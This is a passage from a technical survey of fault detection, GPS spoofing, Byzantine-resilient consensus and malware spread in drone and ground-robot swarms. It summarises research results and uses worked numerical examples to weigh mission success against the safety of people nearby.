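Adding robots to a swarm adds risk as well as spare capacity if each extra robot might hold back the group. Millard (2016) notes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that partially failed robots can cause problems that more robots will not solve.

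Winfield and Nembrini captured the trade-off in a simple model. It assumes that a swarm fails if any robot has dead motors or if every robot has failed completely. If each of N robots has probability p of dead motors and q of complete failure, the swarm's reliability is

(1 − p)^N − q^N

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the best size is between three and four robots, and reliability falls to about 0.90 by 100 robots. The researchers attached a clear warning to this result. The model is crude, since their simulations showed that a swarm can sometimes pull free.

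Bjerknes and Winfield accounted for the time a swarm needs to escape a failed robot. A larger swarm is wider, so it has to travel further before its last member is clear, and it also moves more slowly. In a swarm of N robots, the width grows with the square root of N and the speed falls by the same factor, so the escape time is proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so the model gives 87.9 seconds per robot.

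More robots also means more frequent failures. The model assumes that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, so the expected number of new failures during one escape is roughly

N × 87.9N / 28,800

In the model, a swarm of ten robots suffers an average of 0.3 failures in the time it takes to escape from one, and a swarm of 40 suffers nearly five. The model assumes that a swarm can cope with 10% of its members failing, which is four robots in a swarm of 40. The larger swarm therefore suffers more failures, on average, than it can cope with.

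Bjerknes and Winfield put that swarm's reliability at only 0.5. A swarm of 20 reached 0.9. Making each robot more reliable helped much more than adding robots, and a swarm of 70 could also reach 0.9 if each robot ran for 24 hours between failures.

The figure of 40 is not a general limit. The eight-hour average came from a 2003 study by other researchers, who tracked 13 robots for two years. The 10% allowance came from trials with ten robots, and the model treats every failure as the worst kind. The result also applies only to teamwork, where the robots can't do the task without each other. If each robot could finish the job alone and the others only sped it up, a stuck robot need not hold back the rest.

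### Noticing that a neighbour has failed

Robots in a swarm can limit the damage if they recognise a failed neighbour and stop following it. A simple method is for each robot to send a regular signal and for the others to treat silence as failure. This detects a robot that has lost power, but not one whose motors have failed while its signals still work, which is the more harmful failure in the e-puck swarm. To detect that failure, the other robots have to monitor how their neighbour behaves.

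A moving robot has difficulty telling which of its neighbours are stuck. If two robots drive side by side at the same speed, each looks stationary to the other, while a stuck robot seems to slide backwards. Shefi and colleagues borrowed a solution from locusts, which march in short bursts. Each simulated robot stops briefly at its own random times to watch its neighbours. If a neighbour doesn't move at all during a stop, the robot marks it as faulty. When the robot sets off again, it keeps clear of that neighbour and otherwise ignores it.

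Gradual wear is harder to detect than a sudden stop. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated ten wheeled robots whose motors and sensors slowly deteriorated. To check its motors, each robot records its speed, turning and power use in five-second samples, then compares each sample with its own last 50 seconds and with its neighbours' samples. If a robot keeps repeating a pattern that its neighbours don't show, the method treats this as evidence of a fault. It also keeps a library of past faults so the swarm can recognise them sooner when they recur.

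O'Keeffe counted a robot as faulty once a motor or sensor fell to 75% of full condition. When one robot was wearing out, the method flagged it for a median of 64% to 86% of the time its motor was faulty, depending on the set-up, and 79% to 100% of the time its sensor was faulty. The median false-alarm rate was zero, though some set-ups produced false alarms. Detection tended to come late, when motors had fallen to between 40% and 60%. That was usually soon enough, because robots began getting stuck on the way back to base only at about 30%.

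Comparing neighbours to find faults works only while most of them are healthy. When six or more of the ten robots were wearing out together, the method treated their behaviour as normal and sometimes flagged healthy robots instead. The same weakness would matter when one event affects most of a swarm. In the Melbourne wind, the method could have flagged a drone that held its position, because it would have differed from the rest.

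### What a false alarm costs

*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) reports simulations of faults that come and go. The detection rate stayed at about 75% or higher and the false alarm rate at about 10% or lower, even when both of a robot's "parents" (the robots directly above it in the network) were faulty. These rates held only if the fault was present at least a quarter of the time and the radio corrupted no more than about 10% of the bits at each step.

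Most robots in a working swarm are healthy, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a correct one. If these rates applied to each drone in a single check of ten, one of them faulty, the check would flag an average of 0.75 faulty drones and 0.9 healthy ones. A flagged drone would therefore be slightly more likely to be healthy than faulty.

If the swarm then grounded every flagged drone, the detector could cause more mission failures than the faults would. If all ten drones were healthy and the mission needed eight, three or more false alarms would end it. The chance of that is about 7%, compared with a 1.2% chance of failure from real, independent faults in the same example. Grounding a drone only after two checks agree would cut the false alarm rate to 1%, if the errors in the two checks were independent, but it would also cut the detection rate to 56%.

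A false alarm can also break up a swarm without grounding any robots. In the simulations by Shefi and colleagues, two healthy robots that paused at the same moment each saw the other standing still and marked it as faulty. Robots then stopped following healthy neighbours, and the swarm split into groups heading in different directions.

One remedy was for each robot to act on suspicion only half the time, choosing at random at each moment whether to avoid a suspect robot or treat it as a normal neighbour. With eight of 40 robots stuck, this worked almost as well as perfect detection. Reacting to suspects all the time but at half strength did not work well. Pausing also slows the whole swarm, because some of the robots are always standing still, and a slow search or delivery may endanger the person waiting for help.

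The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Relying less on a suspect robot does little harm and is easy to reverse, unlike an emergency landing. These methods are meant to find broken robots, so they may miss one that an attacker has taken over and made to imitate a healthy one.

### Completing the mission and protecting people

So far, success has meant that enough members were left to finish the job, whatever happened to the others. If every drone that fails in the ten-drone example falls to the ground, the mission succeeds 98.8% of the time, but at least one drone falls on 40% of missions. Even among successful missions, about 39% lose one or two drones.

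Two spare drones raise the mission's chance of success to 0.9998, if we ignore events that affect several drones at once. They also make the ground below more dangerous, because the chance that something will fall rises from 40% to 46%.

Using more drones does not always lead to more falls. If ten drones finish a search in a tenth of the time one would take, the total flying time is the same, and the expected number of falls may be too. But spares that fly from the start add flying time without necessarily shortening the mission. A spare kept on the ground adds no risk of a fall until it launches, but it takes longer to arrive.

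Winfield and Nembrini's ratings also look different once people are nearby. They rated a robot that loses its radio and wanders off as a minor problem, because the rest of the swarm carries on. They gave the same rating to robots that cannot sense obstacles and so may hit them, but noted that both faults could matter in some circumstances. A crowded building is surely one. There, a robot stopped by dead motors may be less dangerous than a wandering one, unless it is blocking an exit.

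Ignoring a faulty neighbour has the same limitation. It lets the swarm continue but leaves a faulty vehicle among people. In O'Keeffe's approach, robots flagged as faulty return to base for repair, which frees the swarm and gets them away from people, as long as they can still make the trip. A vehicle that can't reach base needs a safe place to stop, and someone to keep people away until a crew can collect it.

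## How one vehicle's wrong position can make others collide

A drone that flies normally but broadcasts the wrong position can make its neighbours steer into an obstacle or into each other. This can do more damage than a robot with dead motors, which can hold its swarm back. One of the controllers vulnerable to wrong positions has flown on real drones, but the collisions described here all happened in simulation.

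### Why the controller is a compromise

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues flew 30 drones outdoors without central control (*Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, 2018). Under their rules, drones that get too close move apart, neighbours match velocities, and each drone adjusts towards a preferred speed. Soria, Schiano and Floreano adapted this controller in *SwarmLab* (2020), a drone swarm simulator, and added a term that steers the swarm in a chosen direction. In the missions Yao and colleagues simulated with it, drones that are too far apart also move closer together.

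SwarmLab places virtual drones according to where the obstacles are, and the real drones react to these virtual drones as they would to each other. The push away from a tree therefore has no priority over the pull toward a neighbour.

No setting of the weights is best for everything. If cohesion is too strong, the group pulls its members towards obstacles, and if it is too weak, the group splits up. Vásárhelyi and colleagues looked for good weights with an evolutionary search, which ran 15,000 ten-minute simulations of 100 drones for each result. The search scored each set of weights on six measures, including collision risk, speed and staying connected, and multiplied the scores so that doing well on one measure could not make up for failing another.

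At 4 metres per second, the best candidate scored 0.92 out of 1. It averaged 0.81 over 100 further simulations, with occasional collisions. The search favoured dense flocks, which stay connected and match velocities more easily, and did not specially prioritise eliminating the last few collisions. The researchers therefore increased the repulsion by hand before flying real drones.

### A sideways example

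Suppose a drone is about to pass to the right of a tower while its neighbour passes to the left. Avoidance pushes the drone right, away from the tower, at 0.6 metres per second. Cohesion pulls it left, towards its neighbour, at 0.4 metres per second. The neighbour then starts reporting a position several metres to the left of its true one, so the gap between the drones appears to grow and the pull rises to 0.9.

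| Neighbour's reported position | Push away from tower | Pull towards neighbour | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s away from the tower |
| Too far left | 0.6 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.3 m/s towards the tower |

If the drone is five seconds from the tower and on course to clear it by a metre, the correct report makes it widen the gap to two metres, while the false one makes it move a metre and a half the other way and hit the tower.

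These invented numbers leave out that the push normally grows as the drone gets closer. Even with that growth, the push may not outweigh a false pull. The evolutionary search selected a gentle, long-range push between drones over a hard, short-range one, and a gentle push is probably easier to outweigh.

Like drone B on the hillside, the drone that crashes has no fault of its own. It has the tower's position, and its avoidance rule pushes it in the right direction throughout. A camera pointed at the tower would not help unless the designers also changed how the drone combines the terms. The neighbour with the wrong position flies on, and investigators who recovered only the wreck would find no fault in it.

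### Searching for the weakness

*SwarmFuzz*, a 2023 conference paper by Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, calls this weakness a swarm propagation vulnerability and presents a tool that searches for it. The tool uses a form of fuzzing, which means feeding a program many different inputs to see what makes it fail. SwarmFuzz first simulates a mission without any error to check that nothing collides. It then repeats the mission with a false position in one drone and varies the error until a healthy drone crashes or the search reaches its limit.

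The researchers tested the Vásárhelyi controller (which they call Vicsek, after another of its authors) on a 233.5-metre route with one obstacle about halfway. They ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and error. The 2026 extension added a second tool and a second controller, by Olfati-Saber, which is designed to keep the drones in a regular lattice. The table shows the percentage of missions in which each tool succeeded.

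| Tool and controller | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones | Average for the tool and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool, Vásárhelyi | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% | 48.8% |
| | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% | |
| Second tool, Vásárhelyi | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% | 60.2% |
| | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% | |
| Second tool, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% | 86.5% |
| | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% | |

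"Success" here means that the tool found at least one false position that made a healthy drone fail. The 2023 paper counts only collisions with the obstacle as failures. The extension also counts collisions between drones and cases where a healthy drone stops making progress, so its figures may include missions without a crash. Neither paper counts crashes that the drone with the false position causes directly.

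These percentages don't measure the chance that a faulty receiver will cause a crash, because the tools search for the worst case. For five drones and a 10-metre error, a random search by Yao and colleagues found a crash in 8% of missions, compared with 49% for SwarmFuzz. Even 8% is probably too high for a single accidental error, because the random search made many attempts at each mission.

The two controllers are also hard to compare. The Olfati-Saber missions had 14 obstacles instead of one, and the drones explored an area instead of flying to a destination. The higher success rate may be due as much to the mission as to the controller.

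The first tool found no weakness in the Olfati-Saber controller, but the second found one in most of its missions. The 2023 paper treats a mission as resilient when the search finds nothing. That standard looks much too generous, since every Olfati-Saber mission would have passed it with the first tool. A crash found in simulation gives designers something to fix, but a search that finds none may have missed the conditions that cause one.

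### Larger swarms and smaller gaps

The 2023 results suggest that success rates rose with the size of the swarm because larger swarms were more likely to have a drone pass close to the obstacle. At least one drone came within four metres of it in 20% of missions with five drones, 65% with ten and 98% with fifteen. A drone already close to an obstacle needs only a small push to hit it. In the five-drone missions where the closest drone passed within three metres, a 5-metre error was always enough to cause a crash.

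The researchers added drones without enlarging the starting area, so larger swarms were also denser. The experiment therefore can't show whether fifteen drones spaced farther apart would be as vulnerable. For a designer, clearance from obstacles may be a better warning sign than the number of drones.

### Crashes between healthy drones

Giving avoidance more weight does not necessarily prevent collisions. Yao and colleagues report that misled drones hit obstacles under the Vásárhelyi controller, which puts formation first, while healthy drones hit each other under the Olfati-Saber controller, which puts avoidance first.

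In one case, a false position drew a healthy drone towards an obstacle. The drone stopped to avoid the obstacle, but other drones had hemmed it in, and another healthy drone flew into it. In a second case, a drone following a neighbour with a false position swerved round an obstacle and crossed the path of a drone that was exploring. The fault spread further here than in the tower example, because one healthy drone's reaction put another in danger.

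### How far the results reach

The simulations assume an attacker who knows the route, the obstacle's location and the control algorithm. The tools can also replay a mission until something goes wrong, which nobody can do with a real flight. But the simulated attacker can affect only one drone and cannot alter the messages between drones, so the simulations do not cover everything a capable attacker might do.

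Yao and colleagues left out wind and other disturbances, used a fixed obstacle layout for each type of mission and tested only two controllers. They expect the method to work on other controllers and missions, which is plausible because many controllers use similar rules, but the percentages would probably differ. The percentages also don't necessarily apply to the 30 drones that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew, since SwarmLab uses an adapted version of their controller.

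None of the simulations included people either, who move and may not be on any map. The only obstacles were stationary, and the swarm knew where they were. A drone knocked off course near a crowd is clearly dangerous, but these results don't include an estimate of how often one would hit somebody.

The papers also mention a real accident, a Hong Kong drone show in which 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming. This accident involved a different mechanism, because jamming blocks a signal instead of falsifying it. The jamming also probably affected many of the drones directly, which would make the accident a common-cause failure.

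### Why a drone may miss its own error

Satellite navigation is often wrong by a few metres, so a detector that flagged every small discrepancy would raise alarms constantly. Yao and colleagues report that most detectors for single drones ignore errors below about ten metres. This is usually safe for a drone flying alone with plenty of room.

A swarm has little room for position errors. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes real drones that flew 6 to 10 metres apart at up to 4 metres per second. Their positions were accurate to about 2 metres, and the system lagged by 1.5 seconds, during which a drone at full speed covers 6 metres. With these limits and the wind, the drones could not fly closer together without risking a collision. An extra 5-metre error would use up at least half of that spacing.

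Another kind of safeguard ensures that all members agree on what each has reported. It works against a drone that sends different reports to different neighbours. But in these simulations every member received the same false position, so the members could agree on it and still crash.

### Changing the controller

Yao and colleagues advise designers to allow for sensor error when they tune the weights. They do not report testing a retuned controller, and testing with ordinary noise may not be enough. Vásárhelyi and colleagues tuned their controller with substantial noise and a one-second radio delay, yet SwarmLab's version is still vulnerable. Much of the random noise cancels out because it pushes a drone one way and then the other, but a false position that stays several metres to the left keeps pushing it in the same direction. An earlier model, described in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous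 flying robots* (2013), also included noise and delay but did not explicitly include the loss of satellite positioning.

A designer could limit how strongly any neighbour can pull a drone. In the tower example, a limit of 0.5 metres per second would leave the drone moving away from the tower at 0.1 metres per second. The limit would also weaken cohesion, so the swarm might break up more easily. Wider spacing has drawbacks too. The extra repulsion that Vásárhelyi and colleagues added for real flights made the flock larger and its movements less well matched. Some onboard monitors are designed to guarantee separation mathematically, but neither of these changes provides that guarantee.

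The search tools are most useful for comparing designs before a flight. A simulated mission takes about two minutes, so a team can change the weights or the clearance and run the same search again. The second tool takes about four times as long as the first on the Vásárhelyi controller, but it is the better choice because of what the first missed.

### Checking positions against measured distances

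Drones can often detect a false position by measuring how far apart they are. Mykytyn and colleagues (2023), in *GPS-Spoofing Attack Detection Mechanism for UAV Swarms*, propose comparing the distance between two drones' reported positions with the distance measured by radio. If the two distances differ by more than a threshold, the swarm raises an alarm. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes a similar comparison because a single drone often can't detect a subtle false position reliably.

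In the hillside example, drone A reported a position eight metres too far west. Before B and C moved, the check would have given these results:

| Pair | Distance between reported positions | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 28 m | 20 m |
| A and C | 48 m | 40 m |
| B and C | 20 m | 20 m |

The first row shows that there is a fault but not whether it is in A or B. The three rows together point to A, because only A is in both pairs that disagree.

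The formation also affects whether the error is detected. If A had reported a position eight metres too far north, at right angles to the line, its computed distance from B would have been only about 1.5 metres too long. A threshold loose enough to tolerate ordinary GPS error might miss that. Drones spread over an area would be more likely to detect the error, because some of A's neighbours would be to its north or south.

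Counting disagreements also relies on drones reporting their measurements truthfully. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (2024) argues that reported positions and pairwise distances alone are ineffective for identifying a malicious drone. Its method detects attacks by checking whether the drones' positions could fit the data.

Dev, Madhwal and colleagues (2025), in *SwarmRaft*, go beyond detection and correct the false position. The drones elect a leader, which collects their positions and measured distances and flags any drone that disagrees with most of the others. It then looks for the position x that best fits the measured distances to the unflagged drones, by making this sum as small as possible:

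Σ (distance from x to drone j − measured distance to drone j)²

Each measured distance places the flagged drone somewhere on a circle around a neighbour (or on a sphere, if height is also unknown). Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle normally shows which point is correct.

The method needs a majority of sound receivers, so tolerating f faulty ones takes at least 2f + 1 drones. In simulations using this minimum, the average error after correction fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarm grew. An error of 19 metres is much larger than the position errors that caused the crashes above. A very small swarm that identifies its faulty drone might therefore do better to ignore that drone's position than to correct it. Extra drones improve the correction, although they reduced the clearance from obstacles in the SwarmFuzz missions.

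Dev and colleagues also assume that every drone can reach every other in time, that the drones' computers and radios have not been compromised, and that motion sensors and starting positions are reliable. They measured position errors, not collisions, so their results do not show that the method would prevent the crashes that Yao and colleagues found. The method would also have to work quickly. *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms*, by Abima, Bashir and colleagues, identifies a gap between detecting a false position and responding effectively in real time. GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning systems such as GPS.

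Comparing distances can't reveal an error that every drone shares. If all the reported positions are ten metres too far west, the distances between them are still correct, so the drones may keep their spacing while the whole swarm flies over the wrong place. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, show that the swarm needs an outside reference to correct this, such as a fixed radio beacon or a recognisable landmark. In their simulations, a few drones with such a reference let the rest recover their positions to a median error of 0.39 metres after a shared drift of about ten metres. The references can also fail, for example if a drone flies out of sight of its landmark.

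Even a perfect position check verifies only where the drones are, so it could not detect a false report that one of them had already searched a field.

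## False reports and spreading compromise in mixed air and ground teams

A vehicle with an accurate position can still send its team false reports about what it has found. If a drone wrongly marks a road as clear, ground vehicles may drive down it while people are there. If the drone wrongly marks a field as searched, the team may not return to help a casualty there. Mixed teams depend heavily on such reports because drones observe places the ground vehicles have not reached.

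Most of the evidence comes from field trials that did not study attacks, from mathematical proofs, and from tests on small laboratory robots, so the links to people on a road or in a field are mostly inferred.

### What passes between a drone and ground robots

In *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP*, Miller, Cladera and colleagues (2024) describe a working team in which a drone maps an area and ground robots visit every cluster of cars in it. They chose this task because it resembles search and rescue. In their field tests, the ground robots drove 17.3 km autonomously.

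The vehicles exchange data whenever they come within radio range. The drone divides its time between exploring and flying to each ground robot in turn to pass on its data. The last column of the table is inferred from the design.

| Data | From and to | What a false version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Map of colour, terrain type and height | Drone to ground robots | Lead a robot down a bad route or make it misjudge its own position |
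| Places to visit, marked identified, claimed, visited or unreachable | Shared by all | Leave a place unvisited |
| Which ground proved drivable | Ground robots to each other | Make others choose a bad route or avoid a good one |
| Position and current destination | Ground robots to drone | Send the drone to the wrong place |

Only the drone uses GPS, and only to build the map. The ground robots locate themselves by matching their laser scans against that map. A GPS error that distorted the map could therefore affect the ground robots too.

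A ground robot's mistakes can also affect the drone. The drone looks for each ground robot near its last reported position and destination, so if a report is wrong, the drone wastes flight time searching until it gives up. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a team in which a ground robot can give the drone tasks, so a ground robot's mistake there could also determine where the drone looks.

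### A road marked clear

Suppose the drone maps an empty lane, and ten minutes later a group of walkers enters it. A ground robot that has received the map plans a route down the lane.

In SPOMP, the robot checks the ground ahead with its own laser scanner and picks its next short move from the area the scan shows to be safe, whatever the map shows. An out-of-date map should not by itself make the robot drive into a wall or a person standing in the lane.

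This protection could miss somebody who steps out between scans, because the robot produces a new combined scan only about once per metre of travel. The software can label people in a scan, but every later stage ignores that label. The robot therefore treats a child at the roadside as at best one more obstacle, and nothing makes it slow down or leave extra room. That is acceptable in a prototype that looks for cars, but not in a vehicle that drives through crowds.

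The local check may also be the weakest part of the system. *Stronger Together* (2022) reports more than 6 km of real driving with an earlier air-ground system, whose ground robots had no GPS and also relied on a drone's map. Most of the problems came from the software that steers each robot around nearby obstacles.

### A sector marked searched

A false "searched" mark is harder to catch, because it keeps other vehicles away. Each SPOMP ground robot heads for the nearest place that no other robot has claimed, and the mission is complete once every place has been visited by at least one robot. One false "visited" mark could therefore take a place off every robot's list. A false claim could do the same for a while. A robot that can't reach its destination is supposed to release it for the others, but one that has broken down might never release it.

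No attacker is needed for this to happen. Suppose a casualty is equally likely to be in any of ten sectors, and a drone that flies over the right sector spots the casualty 80% of the time. If it searches the first sector and finds nothing, the chance that the casualty is there falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If the drone's camera was pointing the wrong way, the sector has not been searched and the chance is still 10%. A team that searches the most likely places first would now come back to this sector last.

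It would help to record which vehicle made each mark, when, and with which sensor, instead of storing only a tick on a map. If the operator later discovers the camera fault, they can then put all of that drone's sectors back on the list.

### Members that may send anything

Engineers call a member Byzantine if it may send arbitrary messages, including different values to different neighbours. (The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.) LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, call a member malicious if it breaks the team's rules but sends the same value to all its neighbours. This narrower case fits radio broadcasts, which everyone in range can hear.

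A robot can be Byzantine without being under attack. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, include robots with programming errors or failed components. A drone with a dirty lens could qualify. "Liar" is a convenient short word for any Byzantine robot, whatever the cause.

### Leaving out the extreme values

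Many swarms reach agreement by repeated averaging, with each member moving its own value towards those of its neighbours. This method is simple but easy to disrupt, because a single member that never changes its value can move all the others to that value.

LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a filtered version called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designer chooses a number F, the most liars that any member should have to tolerate among its neighbours. At each step, every honest member does the following:

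1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It drops the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose five vehicles must agree on the depth of water, in centimetres, over a dip in a road. One vehicle has estimated 11. It receives 10, 12, 13 and a false 100, and F is 1. Plain averaging gives

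(10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 100) / 5 = 29.2

The filter drops 100, the highest value above 11, and 10, the only value below it. The result is

(11 + 12 + 13) / 3 = 12

The filter has discarded an honest value as well as the false one, because the vehicle cannot tell which neighbour sent the false value. The vehicle doesn't need to identify that neighbour, and it needs no knowledge of the network beyond its own neighbours.

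LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, in any network, honest members' values always stay within the range of their starting values if each honest member has at most F lying neighbours. Here that range is 10 to 13.

### Why the vehicles may still disagree

Staying within the range does not guarantee that the members will agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four, where F is 2. Each member receives values from everyone in its own group and from two members of the other group. If the groups start with different values, every member treats the two values from the other group as extreme and drops both. No member's value ever changes, even though none of them sends false reports.

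A mixed team could easily have a network like this, in which drones and ground vehicles each receive messages mostly from their own kind. If the drones estimated the water to be 10 centimetres deep and the ground vehicles measured 40, the two groups could disagree indefinitely.

Robustness is the network condition that prevents this. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member that hears from at least r members outside that group. W-MSR brings the honest members to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than F malicious neighbours. A 3-robust network can therefore tolerate one malicious neighbour per honest member.

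Small teams do best when every member can hear every other. The theorems imply that such a team can tolerate F malicious members if it has 2F + 1 members in total, or 3F + 1 if the malicious members can send different values to different neighbours. For one malicious member, a team of three is enough in the first case and a team of four in the second.

Larger teams are harder to check for robustness. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes that determining a network's robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. The links between moving vehicles also keep changing. If a network has too few links, the filtering method can fail even when no robot sends false reports, because, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out, a robot may discard everything its neighbours send.

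Short gaps in contact are less serious. In a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, 14 members faced one source of false reports and lost about half of their links in nine steps out of every ten. They still reached agreement, but more slowly. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) offers a fallback for weaker networks that lets some honest followers agree even if the rest can't. A ground vehicle outside that subset might still be using a different value.

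*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) describes a computer-checked version of the W-MSR proof. The checking exposed imprecise wording in the main theorem and several gaps in the original proof, so the checked version is the better basis for a safety argument that relies on W-MSR.

### Agreed and still wrong

W-MSR limits how far a member that sends false values can move the result, but the result can still be wrong. In the 14-member network, such a member could bring the others to any value within the range of the honest members' estimates by repeatedly reporting that value. If the honest estimates of the water's depth ran from 10 to 60 centimetres, the false value could determine whether a vehicle drove in.

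Honest members may also share a mistake. If three ground vehicles all take their estimates from the same drone's map, the filter counts them as three neighbours that support each other, although there was only one observation. In a mixed team, this is probably a more common problem than deliberately false reports.

The extreme value may even be correct. The report of 100 centimetres could come from the only vehicle to have detected that the road has washed away, and the filter would discard it as it would a false one.

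The same thing can happen to a casualty report. This is an inference from the rule, not a published experiment. Suppose five vehicles all hear each other, F is 1, and each holds a value between 0 (no casualty) and 1 (casualty found). One robot finds somebody and reports 1. The other four each see a single high value, drop it and stay at 0. The robot that made the discovery drops one of the four zeros and averages the rest with its own value:

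(1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

After another step, the robot's value is about 0.06. Neighbours that never detected the casualty have overridden its correct observation. Plain averaging would have left every vehicle at 0.2, which might have prompted someone to look.

LeBlanc and colleagues recommend the rule for cases in which any value in the honest range would be acceptable, such as a shared temperature reading or a common direction of travel. It doesn't suit casualty reports, which should instead trigger a second look, preferably by a vehicle with a different kind of sensor. Checking a false report takes a few minutes of flight time, but discarding a true one could lead to a death. A compromised vehicle could still keep the team busy with invented casualties, so the team needs a way to decide which reports to check first.

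### Signatures and shared records

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several neighbours, which defeats a filter that tolerates false reports from only one. The usual defence is for each vehicle to sign its messages with its own secret key, so the others can check who sent a message and whether it has been altered. The same method can protect the health messages that some onboard monitors use. But a signature can't show that a report is true, and a compromised vehicle may still have a valid key.

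Ledger schemes also record how each robot has behaved. Every robot stores a copy of the same blockchain, a chain of records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, applies the same rules to every robot.

Strobel and colleagues tested this with up to 24 small wheeled robots in an arena 1.9 metres square. The robots had to estimate what share of the floor tiles was white (25%), and they could exchange data only within 10 centimetres of each other. Robots had to spend tokens to send an estimate. The contract rewarded only robots whose estimates were close to the swarm's. All the robots received a basic allowance, but at longer and longer intervals, so a robot that kept sending false estimates eventually ran short of tokens and lost its influence.

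The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points when nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white tiles. The researchers ran each setting five times with real robots. Pooling all the readings without the filter gave a median error of more than 6.5 points in a related test where a quarter of the robots were Byzantine. The swarm took longer to settle as the number of robots sending false reports grew.

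This is good evidence that the method works on real robots, but the task was much easier than a search because the floor never changed and any robot could have estimated the answer alone. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) propose a more general framework for other kinds of observation.

In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated swarms that robots could join during the mission, and showed where the token scheme fails. When half of the original robots lied, their reports pulled the estimate towards zero, and the contract then rejected honest newcomers as outliers. Every robot could read the contract's threshold, so subtler liars kept their reports just inside it.

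Their alternative is to let the robots vote. Each robot uses a private test to list suspects, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots must contribute a number of valid estimates before they can vote.

That waiting period made a large difference in one experiment, where liars kept joining a healthy swarm of 12, two more each time the swarm removed a robot. When newcomers had to contribute ten valid estimates, liars reached as much as 80% of the swarm but fell below a third by the end, after the researchers had stopped adding them. When newcomers had to contribute only one, the liars began voting out honest robots and eventually made up the whole swarm. These results come from simulations, but the researchers also ran four demonstrations with real robots, one for each setting, and found a similar pattern.

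### Honest outliers, delay and energy

Both schemes sometimes punish honest robots. In a simulated run by Strobel and colleagues, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates early on and earned far fewer tokens than the others. Zakir and colleagues found that the vote removed honest robots too, partly because the white tiles were clustered, so robots in different places had different readings. A search area is an extreme case, since it may contain only one casualty. The experiment gives some support to the worry that a voting scheme could remove the robot that found the casualty.

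Votes also take time. Zakir and colleagues set a minimum of 15 seconds between blocks and have the swarm wait five blocks before removing a robot, so the wait is at least 75 seconds. A ground vehicle at walking pace covers about 100 metres in that time. The wait is often longer, because robots that are out of contact can't add blocks, and the routine checks for suspects are about eight minutes apart. A ledger is therefore too slow to stop a vehicle that is about to hit someone, but it could help a team decide which sectors to search again.

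The ledger's storage and radio demands look manageable. In a simulated ten-hour run with 120 robots, it took up 73.6 megabytes, and its traffic used less than 1% of the robots' Wi-Fi capacity. Strobel and colleagues saved energy by having approved robots add the blocks, which avoids the heavy computation that Bitcoin requires. They discuss energy only in general terms, though, so their results don't show how much a ledger would shorten the flight of a drone, which has less energy to spare than a wheeled robot.

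A ledger is useful after an accident because investigators could recover the shared record from a single surviving robot. However, the record would contain only what the robots had reported, including any false reports.

### When the compromise itself spreads

All these defences work only while few enough vehicles send false reports. Malicious software could increase that number during a mission by spreading in a cascade, copying itself from one vehicle to the next.

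CONCORDIA's *Cyber-attack impacts on multi-UAV missions*, by researchers from Imperial College London and Airbus, describes a model of an attack that spreads between drones surveying a fire. The model traces the attack along the links between vehicles and estimates how much of the area the remaining drones can still cover. The researchers report their conclusions only in general terms, but a simple epidemic model shows the main effect.

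As an invented example, suppose each compromised vehicle in a large team compromises another every ten minutes on average while it stays connected. If the team isolates compromised vehicles after T minutes on average, each one compromises about T / 10 others. The outbreak dies out if that number is below one. If it is 0.5, for example, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two vehicles including the first.

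| Average time to isolation | New cases per compromised vehicle | Average total compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 minutes | 0.8 | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | Grows until few healthy vehicles are left, unless it dies out early by chance |

Speed matters most close to the threshold. Cutting the isolation time from eight minutes to five reduces the average total by more than half.

Short flights also limit the damage. Even with a 20-minute isolation time, the model gives an average of only about six compromised vehicles after 25 minutes. But a ground vehicle may run for hours, and it could pass the malware to newly arriving drones without showing any symptoms itself. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) mentions research on "carrier" devices, which can pass on malware that targets a different operating system. A ground vehicle might do the same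 with malware that affects only drones.

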